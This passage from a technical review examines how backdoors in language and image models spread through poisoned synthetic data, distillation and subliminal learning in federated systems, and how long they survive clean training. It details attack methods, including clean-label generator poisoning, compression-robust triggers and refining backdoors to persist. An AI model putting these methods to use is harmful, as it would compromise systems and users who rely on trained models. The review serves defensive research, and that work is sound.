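The effect varied widely. With Llama 3 models and triggers chosen to suit Alpaca, the student answered harmful questions in 23.9% of triggered cases after distillation on Alpaca. When the attacker chose triggers to suit three datasets, the rate reached 59.9% for a student distilled on one of them, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Some other high figures are misleading. A Qwen student answered 63.3% of harmful questions with the trigger, but it also answered 45.3% without it, so distillation had damaged its safety training generally.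 A Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher answered harmful questions about equally often with the trigger (20.7%) and without it (21.1%).

The results were clearer for a harmless test behaviour, replying in French. With the same pairing of Llama 2 and Mistral, 68.6% of replies were in French when the trigger was present and 3.3% when it was absent, so the backdoor had passed between models from different companies.

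For this attack to work, the attacker has to anticipate roughly what data the student will learn from, although triggers chosen for one general English dataset often worked on others. The student also has to learn from the teacher's probabilities. The result therefore doesn't apply to a federated server that only collects finished reviews or pictures from a generator, but it does apply to one that distils an open language model directly into the starting model. More generally, a backdoor can affect a model's predictions on examples that don't contain the complete trigger, which matters wherever federated participants exchange predictions.

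### Image generators that draw the trigger unasked

When the synthetic data are images, an attacker can exploit the fact that the server will ask for every class in its task. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, trained diffusion models on data in which only the target class contained the trigger. If the target class is "airplane", the attacker adds a faint pattern to the airplane images and leaves the other classes unchanged. The diffusion model has then seen airplanes only with the pattern, so the ordinary prompt "airplane" is enough to make it generate images containing the pattern.

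This is clean-label poisoning, because the labels stay correct. A picture of an airplane with a faint pattern is still labelled "airplane", so comparing pictures with labels reveals no mismatch. The classifier learns to associate the pattern with "airplane" because the pattern never appears with any other label. When the attacker later adds the pattern to a photograph of a dog, the classifier labels it "airplane". By contrast, the datasets poisoned by tampering with an instruction contained hundreds of openly mislabelled examples.

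Lu and colleagues first trained a small diffusion model from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. They generated an equal number of images for each class, mixed them one to one with clean real images, and trained a classifier on the mixture. They compared the result with conventional attacks that placed the same triggers directly in real training images. In the "full" condition, every target-class image in the poisoned CIFAR-10 data carried the trigger, and in the "half" condition, half did. The direct attacks poisoned a matching share of the classifier's training set.

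| Trigger | ASR, direct attack (full) | ASR, through the generator (full) | ASR, direct attack (half) | ASR, through the generator (half) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SIG | 96.80% | 99.61% | 91.43% | 76.30% |
| LC | 67.27% | 72.19% | 36.18% | 14.13% |
| Narcissus | 98.79% | 63.29% | 97.88% | 58.61% |
| COMBAT | 97.72% | 75.03% | 93.28% | 63.51% |
| U-COMBAT | 97.72% | 79.80% | 93.28% | 65.22% |

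SIG is a simple wave-like pattern, and the generator copied it well enough to match the direct attack. Narcissus and COMBAT depend on finer detail, and the generator lost some of it. Lu and colleagues adapted COMBAT for this purpose into U-COMBAT, which uses one smooth pattern for all images.

When only half the target images contained triggers, the generator drew the pattern less consistently, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell further than it did for the direct attack with every trigger. An attacker who can poison only part of a generator's training data is therefore less effective than one who controls all of it.

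In the full condition, the classifiers' clean accuracy was between 94.15% and 94.39%. A classifier that used an untampered generator reached 94.53%, and one trained without synthetic images reached 93.8%. The tampered generator's images therefore improved clean accuracy, and a developer who tested them this way would have had no obvious reason for suspicion.

Half of each classifier's training images were real and clean, but this did not prevent the backdoor. The result is somewhat relevant to federated learning, where clients contribute clean private data. However, Lu and colleagues mixed real and synthetic images from the start, while in federated learning the clients' data arrives only after the starting model has finished training on synthetic examples.

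Lu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on CLIP's fixed features using only generated images. The attack success rate (ASR) reached 64.5% with U-COMBAT and 60.3% with SIG. This setup resembles one-shot methods such as FedDoG, although FedDoG guides and filters its images in ways they did not test.

### Why tampering with Stable Diffusion is harder

Operators are more likely to download a version of Stable Diffusion, the generator that GPT-FL uses, than a diffusion model trained from scratch on small images. An attacker would fine-tune the existing model on poisoned images, which Lu and colleagues say takes about an hour, compared with hundreds of GPU-hours to train a comparable model from scratch. When they did this with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the COMBAT trigger, the backdoor barely reached the classifier, where its ASR was 2.5%.

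They identify three obstacles:

1. **Strong priors.** Stable Diffusion has learned from an enormous number of pictures what a golf ball looks like. A short period of fine-tuning on golf balls with a faint pattern does little to change that.
2. **Latent compression.** To save computation, the model works on a compressed version of each image and expands the result into pixels at the end. Compression keeps shapes and colours and discards very fine detail, which is where a faint trigger sits.
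3. **Denoising.** A fine, irregular pattern looks much like the noise that the model removes at each step, so a little more of it tends to disappear each time.

Simple fine-tuning also made the pattern leak into pictures of other classes, which lowered image quality and weakened the link between the pattern and the target label.

Lu and colleagues made the trigger smooth, so that it would survive compression, and identical in every image, so that the model could learn it easily. During fine-tuning, they rewarded the model for keeping triggered pictures distinct from clean ones and for leaving the other classes unchanged. With all these changes, the ASR rose to 46.5% for the adapted COMBAT trigger and reached 63.7% for SIG. The ASR was only 0.2% without the reward for leaving the other classes unchanged.

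The comparison is imperfect because the 2.5% figure is for COMBAT alone, and the paper gives no corresponding result for SIG, which might have survived simple fine-tuning better. For the fine-tuning experiments, Lu and colleagues also made the trigger somewhat stronger at test time than it had been in the poisoned training images, which probably raised the ASR. Still, a rate near 50% from a widely used type of generator is high enough to matter, and the method works without cooperation from the person who writes the prompts.

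However, those prompts were bare class names, while GPT-FL uses fuller descriptions. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the pattern still appears in images made from such descriptions. Stable Diffusion v1.5 is also old, and newer generators compress images differently.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all the attacks described so far, the synthetic data or the teacher's predictions contain something connected with the trigger. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they named subliminal learning. They gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers also developed a preference for owls, although there were no references to owls in the data. The trait transferred only when both models came from the same base model.

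Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical reason for this condition. In simplified form, suppose the teacher and the student both start from the same parameters, and a small amount of training has changed the teacher's parameters by $\Delta$. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by roughly $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, with step size $\eta$, its parameters change by $\delta = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. Then

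$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. Training on numbers pulls the student towards everything the teacher learned, including its preference for owls. If the two models start from different parameters, their matrices differ and the guarantee no longer holds. If they have different architectures, $\Delta$ does not describe a change the student could make.

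The effect extends to backdoors. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen language model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. This teacher then generated number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. Three students from the same base model were trained to match the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 of these sequences. They answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of the others. For prompts with female names, the teachers' rate was 95.5%, and the individual students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

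Matching probabilities made a large difference. A student trained only on the numbers, as it would be with an ordinary synthetic dataset, needed 4.5 million sequences. Its rate then peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. The synthetic datasets in the main federated experiments contain 10,000 examples. Simpler traits need less data, but a dataset of that size seems too small to pass on a hidden backdoor of this kind unless the clients also receive probabilities.

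### Whether generators and clients share a starting point

In the federated systems described earlier, the generator and the clients' models do not share a common origin. GPT-4, DALL-E or Stable Diffusion produces the data, and the clients train comparatively small classifiers that differ from the generator in size, architecture and even kind of output. Under the condition that Cloud and colleagues found, a trait could not pass subliminally from the generator to these classifiers.

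At least one exception is plausible. Some federated systems fine-tune a language model across clients, and an operator might use the same open model to generate the synthetic text and as the starting model for fine-tuning. If someone had tampered with the copy that generates the text, the clean starting model would still share that copy's origin.

The condition also holds more often among the federated models. In FedDF, the clients' models and the server's averaged model usually descend from the same parameters, whereas each participant in FedMD uses a different network.

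An experiment with handwritten digits suggests that such small classifiers are susceptible too. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Cloud and colleagues trained a digit classifier with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. A student that learned only from those three outputs classified over 50% of test digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The paper attributes subliminal learning in language models to the student acquiring one fixed shift in its internal activations. This explanation failed for the digit classifier, so the mechanism there is still unclear. None of this work tests a backdoor in a federated system.

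Later studies have also found that the teacher and student need not be copies of the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small language models that differed in starting parameters, training data, size or architecture. A preference for an animal passed through number sequences in every setup, but far less strongly than between copies of one model. Between copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students scored higher than every control student, and their median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. Between two different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at language generally.

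When students matched the teacher's probabilities instead, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But all the models predicted text and shared much of their vocabulary, unlike an image generator and a ten-class classifier.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the effect is robust. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argued that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and that it disappears when fine-tuning updates all the parameters. Tang and colleagues then obtained the effect with full fine-tuning, so LoRA is not necessary, although the result does depend on training details.

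Ordinary prose can also carry traits. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, asked a model with a favourite animal to paraphrase unrelated text faithfully. Training a student on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed opinions between models from different companies. A Gemma teacher model answered everyday questions briefly under a system prompt that told it to favour a particular person, country or religion. The researchers deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject, yet student models from other families trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. In one test, a Qwen student named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 96% of cases and a newer Gemma student did so in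 6%, while students trained on clean data never did. The researchers also made a triggered version, in which mentioning Reagan made students more favourable to Catholicism, and it survived the filters they applied to the data.

These results show that having a different initialisation from the teacher does not generally protect a student language model. They are less direct evidence about a tampered generator, because a system prompt steered the teacher and its weights were unchanged. The effect was much stronger for open-ended questions, where the teacher has more freedom in its wording, than for questions with few reasonable answers. A request for invented film reviews is very open-ended. However, the students were language models that expressed an opinion in words, whereas a classifier outputs only labels. None of these experiments shows a subliminal signal that makes a classifier choose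 an attacker's target class.

The effect of the clients' clean data on such a signal is also hard to predict. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which subliminal transfer almost vanished once 25% of the training data came from an unbiased teacher. In its own experiments, which add a trigger, more clean data could strengthen the transfer when the number of poisoned examples was fixed. Those experiments mixed clean and poisoned examples in one training set, while federated clients fine-tune on private data after the server has finished training on the synthetic examples.

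## What happens to a backdoor planted in the starting model?

Some systems use the synthetic dataset only to train the starting model. The clients then train on their own clean data, so the backdoor is useful to the attacker only if it survives that training. Xi Li and colleagues tested this in two papers and got opposite results. In one, the backdoor still worked almost every time after 50 rounds, and in the other it had nearly disappeared.

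### From the synthetic dataset to every client

In a system like GPT-FL, the starting model picks up the backdoor when the server trains it on the poisoned dataset, and every client then receives a copy. Averaging does not remove a backdoor that all the clients share. If $w_0$ stands for the starting parameters and $d_k$ for the change that client $k$ makes during local training, the new model is

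$$w_1 = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_0 + d_k) = w_0 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, d_k$$

because the clients' weights add up to 1. The starting parameters pass through in full, and the backdoor weakens only as far as the clients' combined changes weaken it. A malicious client's backdoor, by contrast, sits in that client's own $d_k$, and with ten clients of equal size the server multiplies it by 0.1.

In FedMD, which has no common starting model, honest clients plant the backdoor themselves when they train their own networks on the poisoned public dataset. Li and colleagues write the loss that client $i$ minimises at this stage as

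$$\mathcal{L}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_i(x_k),\, y_k\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_i(B(x_k, \Delta)),\, t\big)$$

where $f_i$ is the client's model and $\ell$ measures how wrong an answer is. The first sum covers the $m$ clean examples and the second the $n$ triggered ones, labelled $t$. When the client moves on to its private data, the second sum disappears. These clients never average their parameters, so a hospital with a lot of data could lose the backdoor while a smaller one keeps it.

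Li and colleagues argue that private training is unlikely to remove the backdoor because the private datasets are small. That is plausible for their cross-device setting. If they divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 evenly among 50 clients, each had 1,000, compared with 10,000 in the public dataset. The argument is weaker for their five-client setting, where each client would have had 10,000, as many as the public dataset. They didn't test the argument in either setting. All their clients trained on the poisoned dataset again during distillation, so the results don't show whether private training alone would have removed the backdoor.

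### Why clean training might spare a backdoor or erode it

A client's loss measures mistakes on that client's own examples. If none of them contains the trigger, a model with the backdoor can have the same loss as a model without it, so minimizing the loss doesn't require removing the backdoor. This is the main reason to expect a backdoor to survive. But a neural network uses the same parameters for many purposes. Clean training changes those parameters, and the link between trigger and target class may decay because no example reinforces it.

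Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, cover both possibilities with one formula. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's answer to triggered inputs. After one step of clean training it becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}' \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}$$

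Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Each gradient points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. If the two gradients are perpendicular, their product is zero and clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the product is positive and weakens it if the product is negative.

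Zhan and colleagues measured this in language models that fix software, outside federated learning. They planted a backdoor in models of three sizes, and the product was negative in all three, meaning that clean data worked against the backdoor even though it contained no triggers. This is probably because a triggered input is mostly an ordinary input, so training a model to answer ordinary inputs correctly also affects how it answers triggered ones. After 3,000 clean updates, the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen from 100% in each model to 8% in the smallest, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest.

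The ASR can also stay high for some time while the backdoor underneath it weakens. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the target class a probability of 99% on a triggered review, which is a loss of 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a constant product of −2, each clean step adds 0.002 to the loss. After 300 steps the probability is down to 54%, but the model still gives the attacker's answer. After 400 steps it is 44%, and the model gives the correct one. (In real training the product changes from step to step.)

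*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports a decline of roughly this shape. A dishonest server planted a backdoor in a federated language model that answers medical questions, and a client then trained the finished model further on clean data. The ASR started at 95% and was still 80% after 20 steps, but fell to 42% after 40 steps and 8% after 100. Each step used only five question-answer pairs. The trigger was a request that real users might make. The paper suggests that clean training can erode such a trigger more easily than a rare word, which seems reasonable, but the experiment did not include a rare word for comparison.

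### Two experiments with opposite results

In the workshop paper by Li and colleagues, which involved no distillation, the ASR after 50 rounds was between 93.76% and 98.98% on AG-News and at least 99.54% on the film reviews of SST-2. Models without a backdoor already had an ASR of 11% to 42% on the film reviews, so not all of that result can be attributed to the backdoor. On AG-News their ASR was at most 2.3%, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the effect there.

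On CIFAR-10, with the tennis ball as the trigger, the ASR was 74.43% with IID data and 78.59% with non-IID data. Clean accuracy was about four percentage points below that of the attack-free system, which made the attack easier to notice than on text, where the difference was mostly under one point.

In the IJCNN paper, Li and colleagues examined a system that also uses synthetic data for distillation in every round. To isolate the starting model's contribution, they pre-trained on a poisoned dataset but distilled with a clean one. The backdoor worked well at first, but the ASR gradually fell to about 10%. When they used the poisoned dataset for both steps, the ASR stayed above 80%. They found much the same when the clients' models had different architectures. Ten percent is above the 1.96% they measured in this setting without an attack, so a trace of the backdoor may have remained.

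| | Workshop paper, text | Workshop paper, CIFAR-10 | IJCNN paper, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Odd token or neutral sentence | Tennis ball | White square |
| Classes relabelled | All except the target | Dogs only | All except the target |
| Clients per round | 15 of 100, or 10 of 10 | 15 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
| Local training per round | 3 passes | 3 passes | 5 passes |
| Clients' learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
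| Distillation on clean synthetic data | None | None | Every round |
| ASR after 50 rounds | 94% to almost 100% | 74% to 79% | About 10% |

The papers call the local training "iterations" in their settings but "epochs", meaning full passes over the client's data, elsewhere. The table assumes passes.

### Which differences could matter

The trigger probably doesn't explain the gap between the two CIFAR-10 results. The backdoor with the white square faded, even though the square is the same in every picture and came with about nine times as many poisoned images as the tennis ball. Both should have made the backdoor stronger. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that models forget poisoned examples less often during training when there are more of them and the trigger is stronger. However, it measured forgetting while the poisoned examples were still in the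 training data, which is not quite the same as the fading seen here.

The clients' learning rate cannot explain this gap either, because it was 0.001 in both experiments. But a low learning rate may well explain why the text backdoors lasted. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) fine-tuned poisoned versions of BERT, a language model, on clean SST-2 reviews. At a learning rate of 0.00002, every backdoor in the comparison kept working. At 0.00005 they began to weaken, and at 0.00007 two older kinds had an ASR below 50%. The clients in the workshop paper trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, at 0.00001, half the lowest of these rates. Nobody has repeated the federated experiment at a higher rate.

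Image classifiers respond in the same way. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), the ASR remained high after 100 passes over clean data when fine-tuning used the same small learning rate as pre-training. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor disappeared almost immediately. However, raising the learning rate can also hurt normal performance. *When the World Lies* (2026) tested it on world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. At a low rate, an agent trained with the poisoned model scored 952 normally and 17 when the trigger was present. At a rate 30 times higher, the trigger no longer affected the score, but fine-tuning at that rate also cut the score of an agent trained with an untampered model from 957 to 156.

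*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, and that large initial learning rates speed this up. A strongly convex loss has a single lowest point, which clean training reaches from any starting model. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex, and many different parameter settings can fit the clean data about equally well, some of which may contain the backdoor. For that situation, *BadCLIP++* (2026) derives a bound showing that a clean step need not lower the ASR at all if the learning rate is small and the clean and backdoor gradients point the same way.

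The server averaged a similar number of models per round in the two CIFAR-10 experiments, 15 in one and 10 in the other, although the share of clients in each round was very different. The amount of clean training behind each model differed far more. If the researchers split all 50,000 images evenly, a client in the workshop paper's IID test had 500 images and went through 1,500 in a round, while a client in the IJCNN ablation had 5,000 and went through 25,000. Final clean accuracy was about 65% in the workshop test and about 82% in the comparable full attack in the IJCNN ablation, which suggests that the IJCNN models had moved much further from the synthetic starting point.

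This seems the most promising explanation that involves the clients, but the text results are evidence against it. Clients in the ten-client text experiments also had about ten times as much data as those in the hundred-client ones, yet the backdoor was no weaker. The low learning rate may have protected the backdoor in both settings. An experiment that varied only the amount of data per client could settle the question.

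Clean distillation is the other strong candidate for the cause of the forgetting. In each round of the ablation, the server trained the averaged model for another five passes on synthetic examples without triggers, at half the clients' learning rate. Li and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the clients' local training, but their experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the server distills in every version. A version without distillation would be the relevant test for systems like GPT-FL, which don't distill, and the drop to 10% may overstate how quickly they would lose the backdoor.

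The two papers also seem to have measured ASR on different models. The IJCNN paper reports the average ASR of the clients' own models, while the workshop paper appears to report the ASR of the shared model. A client's model has just had a round of clean training, so its ASR could be lower than that of the shared model, which is the average of all the clients' models.

Some of the disagreement probably has a cause that neither paper describes. Both tested AG-News with ten clients, the same trigger sentence and the same learning rates for pre-training and local training. The workshop paper found an ASR of 95.57% with IID data and 98.98% with non-IID data. The IJCNN paper found 76.07% and 71.00%, even though its system kept reusing the poisoned dataset. GPT-4 may have written a less effective dataset the second time. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that which model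 writes the poisoned examples strongly affects how long a backdoor survives later training, even when it doesn't affect whether the backdoor takes hold. Neither federated experiment compared generators, or several datasets from the same generator.

### How long backdoors last in longer training

Fifty rounds is far fewer than the 600 or so that Google's keyboard model needed. Experiments with malicious clients give some idea of what happens in later rounds, because once the attacker leaves, honest clients fine-tune a poisoned model on clean data, as they do after poisoned pre-training.

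*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that conventional backdoors of this kind typically decay within 100 to 200 rounds of the attacker's departure. The paper's own attack, which trains the model to represent triggered examples like genuine members of the target class instead of only tying the trigger to a label, still worked after 1,000 rounds. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers took part for 400 rounds on non-IID CIFAR-10 and then left. An ordinary BadNets backdoor gradually declined, while one with an optimised trigger stayed strong.

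Both of the durable attacks adjust the trigger to the model during federated training. Someone who poisons a synthetic dataset beforehand has to choose the trigger before the clients start training, so the conventional backdoors are a better guide to how long the backdoor will last. They suggest that a backdoor still strong at round 50 could be gone by round 200. The comparison is rough because the amount of clean training in a round varies so much between systems.

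An attacker who supplies a finished model has more options. Zhan and colleagues refined their backdoored models before release to strengthen the backdoor and align its gradient with that of clean training. In the middle-sized model, this raised the ASR measured after 3,000 clean updates from 20% to 74%. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so it threatens servers that download a ready-made starting model, but an attacker who can only tamper with the synthetic data can't use it.

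Their experiments also show that the last remnant of a backdoor can be hard to remove. After the clean updates, they trained the models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded solving software problems. In the main test, the attack success rate of the unrefined backdoor barely changed, going from 8% to 7%, from 20% to 20% and from 7% to 8%. Even a rate that low may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

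*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, proposes forgetting as a defence. Its system differs from federated learning in that trainers take turns updating a single model, one per step, and their updates are not averaged. Malicious trainers plant the backdoor again on each of their turns. With half of the trainers malicious, forgetting alone left the ASR at 99.52%. The ASR fell to 7.20% when the model's owner also checked a tenth of the steps and gave fewer turns to trainers caught cheating. These checks do not apply when the starting model is poisoned but the clients are honest, because no client is cheating.

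One number from the study is more relevant. The researchers used the same kind of network as Li and colleagues, ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10 and a small square patch as the trigger. They estimated that the backdoor could withstand 27 honest steps in a row before the ASR fell below 50%. Their formula for the expected number of steps until that happens is

$$\mu_A = \frac{1 - q^{\pi+1}}{p\, q^{\pi+1}}$$

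where $p$ and $q$ are the chances that the next trainer is malicious or honest, and $\pi$ is the number of honest steps the backdoor can withstand. As $p$ approaches zero, $\mu_A$ approaches $\pi + 1$, or 28 steps. With only honest trainers, then, the theory returns the lifespan that the researchers put into it, and it cannot predict the lifespan of a different backdoor. Theirs took only two malicious steps to plant. The server in the IJCNN paper trained its image model on the poisoned dataset for 150 full passes, which probably leaves a much more durable backdoor.

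## How does distillation spread and renew the backdoor?

Some systems keep using the synthetic dataset for distillation in every round. If the dataset is poisoned, the models keep training on triggered examples long after the clients have received the starting model. Models that still have the backdoor can pass it to models that have lost it, and the attacker's labels can plant it again. How much each effect contributes depends on the distillation loss.

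### When clients match an average

In FedMD, which Li and colleagues attacked with a poisoned public dataset, clients train towards the group's average logits. If $z_i(x)$ stands for the logits that client $i$'s model gives example $x$, the server sends all $N$ clients the average

$$\hat{z}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i(x)$$

Each client then trains its model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{f_i} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}\big(z_i(x_k),\, \hat{z}(x_k)\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(z_i(B(x_k, \Delta)),\, \hat{z}(B(x_k, \Delta))\big)$$

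The first sum covers the $m$ clean examples and the second the $n$ triggered ones, where $B$ inserts the trigger $\Delta$ as before. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

It is zero when they are identical. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities before the comparison. The original FedMD compared raw logits instead, and Li and Wang did not expect the choice to have a large effect.

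The attacker's labels don't appear in this loss. They affect the clients' models at the start, when each client trains on the public dataset in the ordinary way, but during the exchange a client learns only from the other clients' predictions.

An illustration with invented numbers shows what follows. Take one triggered image, two classes and ten clients. In six of the models the backdoor is intact, and the target class has a logit 3 higher than the other class, which gives it a probability of 0.95. Clean training has worn the backdoor away in the other four, where the target's logit is 2 lower and its probability is 0.12. The target's average lead is

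$$\frac{6 \times 3 - 4 \times 2}{10} = 1$$

and the softmax turns a lead of 1 into a probability of 0.73. Before the exchange, six of the ten models misclassify the image. If every model then learns to match the average exactly, all ten misclassify it. The six have become less confident and the four have regained the backdoor.

Averaging logits also differs from taking a vote, because a confident minority can outweigh the majority. If only three models had a lead of 6 and the other seven trailed by 2, the average lead would be 0.4 and the target's probability 0.60. In the attack that Yu and colleagues devised, malicious clients exploit this deliberately by scrambling their logits and then enlarging them so that they count for more in the average. With a poisoned public dataset, nobody has to falsify anything, because an honest client whose model has learned the trigger well will report large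 logits for the target class.

The same averaging works against the attacker once most models have lost the backdoor. If all ten trail by 2, the average trails by 2, and every client learns a probability of 0.12. Li and colleagues argue that each round of distillation reinforces the backdoor, because all the clients trained on the same contaminated data and so agree about triggered examples. Their loss function supports only the weaker claim that matching brings the clients closer to the average, because nothing in the formula raises the average.

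Real networks might still restore the backdoor better than the formula suggests. The clients have already trained on these triggered images, and a model may still assign the memorized images to the target class after the trigger has stopped working on new ones. Training on them again could then restore the trigger's effect on new images. This is a guess, but one of Li and colleagues' experiments fits it.

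In that experiment, Li and colleagues varied the share of the public dataset that clients used in each exchange from 20% to 100%. They used five clients with different networks and IID CIFAR-10 data. The attack success rate rose with the share, but using smaller shares reduced it by at most 12%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, which they attribute to the clients returning to their private data after each exchange.

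The number of triggered images helps explain the small effect. With 1,800 in the dataset, a random 20% sample contains about 360. Over 50 rounds of fresh samples, each triggered image would come up about ten times. Using a smaller sample to save bandwidth, as FedMD does with its 5,000 examples per round, therefore reduces the clients' exposure without ending it. The experiment did not include a share of zero or a clean public dataset, so we can't tell how much of the ASR in FedMD comes from distillation and how much was left over from the start.

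### When the server distils

Wu and colleagues studied a system built on FedDF, in which the server averages the clients' models and then trains the result further by distillation. In their version this extra training uses the synthetic dataset, and the model learns from both the clients' average logits and the dataset's own labels. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{|D_{\text{syn}}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{syn}}} \Big[ \alpha\, \mathrm{CE}\big(G(x), y\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(\bar{g}(x)/\tau) \,\big\|\, \sigma(G(x)/\tau)\big) \Big]$$

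Here $D_{\text{syn}}$ is the synthetic dataset and $|D_{\text{syn}}|$ is the number of examples in it. The student is the model being trained, $G(x)$ is its logits, and $y$ is the label in the dataset. The teachers are the round's clients, and $\bar{g}(x)$ is the average of their logits. The softmax is $\sigma$, and $\tau$ is its temperature. CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives the label. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the labels count relative to the teachers.

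The factor $\tau^2$ corrects for the effect of temperature on the gradients. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* explains that the gradients from softened probabilities shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\tau^2$. Without the factor, raising the temperature would also reduce the teachers' influence.

The cross-entropy term is an addition to the original FedDF, in which the student learned only from the teachers because Lin and colleagues used unlabelled images. A label term is a standard part of distillation, and *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* found that a small one helps the student when the labels are correct. In a poisoned dataset, the attacker chooses the labels on the triggered images.

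Continue the illustration with $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the values that Wu and colleagues used by default. Let $p$ be the probability that the teachers' average gives the target class, and $q$ the student's. Apart from a constant, the loss on the triggered image is

$$-\big[\alpha + (1-\alpha)p\big] \ln q \;-\; (1-\alpha)(1-p) \ln(1-q)$$

which is least when

$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,p$$

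When six teachers favour the target and four do not, $p$ is 0.73 and the student's best value is 0.78. If the target trails by 2 in all ten teachers, $p$ is 0.12 but the best value is 0.30, because the poisoned label moves the student towards the target even when no client has the backdoor.

(These figures take the divergence from teacher to student, as Lin and colleagues do. Wu and colleagues print the student's probabilities first, which may only be a matter of notation. Taken literally, their version would give 0.79 and 0.26.)

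A probability of 0.30 is not enough to change the student's answer. But the clients start the next round from this student, so the effect can build up. If the clients' own training did not change the trigger's effect, the probability would go from 0.12 to 0.30, then 0.44, then 0.55, and the student would misclassify the image from the third round on. If each round of clean training instead reduces the target's lead by 0.3, the clients' models misclassify the image only after the sixth round. If it reduces the lead by more than about 0.4, they never misclassify it.

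In this simple model, the long-run result depends on the balance between what clean training removes and what distillation puts back, not on whether the starting model had the backdoor. A real backdoor involves thousands of images and millions of parameters, and the clients' training will not remove the same amount every time.

### Starting clean and distilling on poison

In one ablation, Wu and colleagues trained the starting models on a clean synthetic dataset and used the poisoned one only for distillation, with IID CIFAR-10 data and all clients taking part in every round. The attack took about 40 rounds to match the success rate of the full attack, which was above 80% throughout. They report similar results when the clients' architectures differed. Clean accuracy changed little.

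The reverse arrangement, with a poisoned start and clean distillation, ended near 10%. In this system, the distillation dataset affects the final result more than the starting model does, and a poisoned start mainly makes the attack work sooner. An operator who checks the starting model carefully but distils on unchecked data would delay the attack by about 40 rounds. That could be enough for a system that trains briefly, but many federated systems run for hundreds of rounds.

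Wu and colleagues attribute the delay to the clean models' initial disagreement on triggered examples. In the illustration's terms, the teachers pull the student away from the target in the early rounds and only the labels pull it closer. The amount of training supports this reading. The server distils for five passes per round, so by round 40 it has trained on the poisoned dataset for 200 passes, compared with 150 when it uses the same data for pre-training. This is a lot of ordinary training on false labels, even with a label weight of only 0.2 and a lower learning rate.

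The ablation therefore doesn't show that exchanging predictions creates a backdoor where there was none. A run with $\alpha = 0$ would test that. The formula suggests that the attack would then fail if the models started clean, because clean teachers would predict the correct class for nearly every triggered image. For systems like the original FedDF, which use no labels, the published result may overstate the danger of poisoned distillation data alone.

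The evidence that the backdoor spreads between architectures is also limited, because the models tested were similar. The clients all used ResNet-18 for images or DistilBERT for text, with a few extra layers added near the output. In Li and colleagues' version, each client's model had one to three of these layers, 128 to 256 units wide. Neither study tested a convolutional network with a transformer, which would be a harder test because the two process images in quite different ways. The exchange uses only predictions, so there is no obvious reason why the backdoor should fail to spread between them.

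### Local training, temperature and label weight

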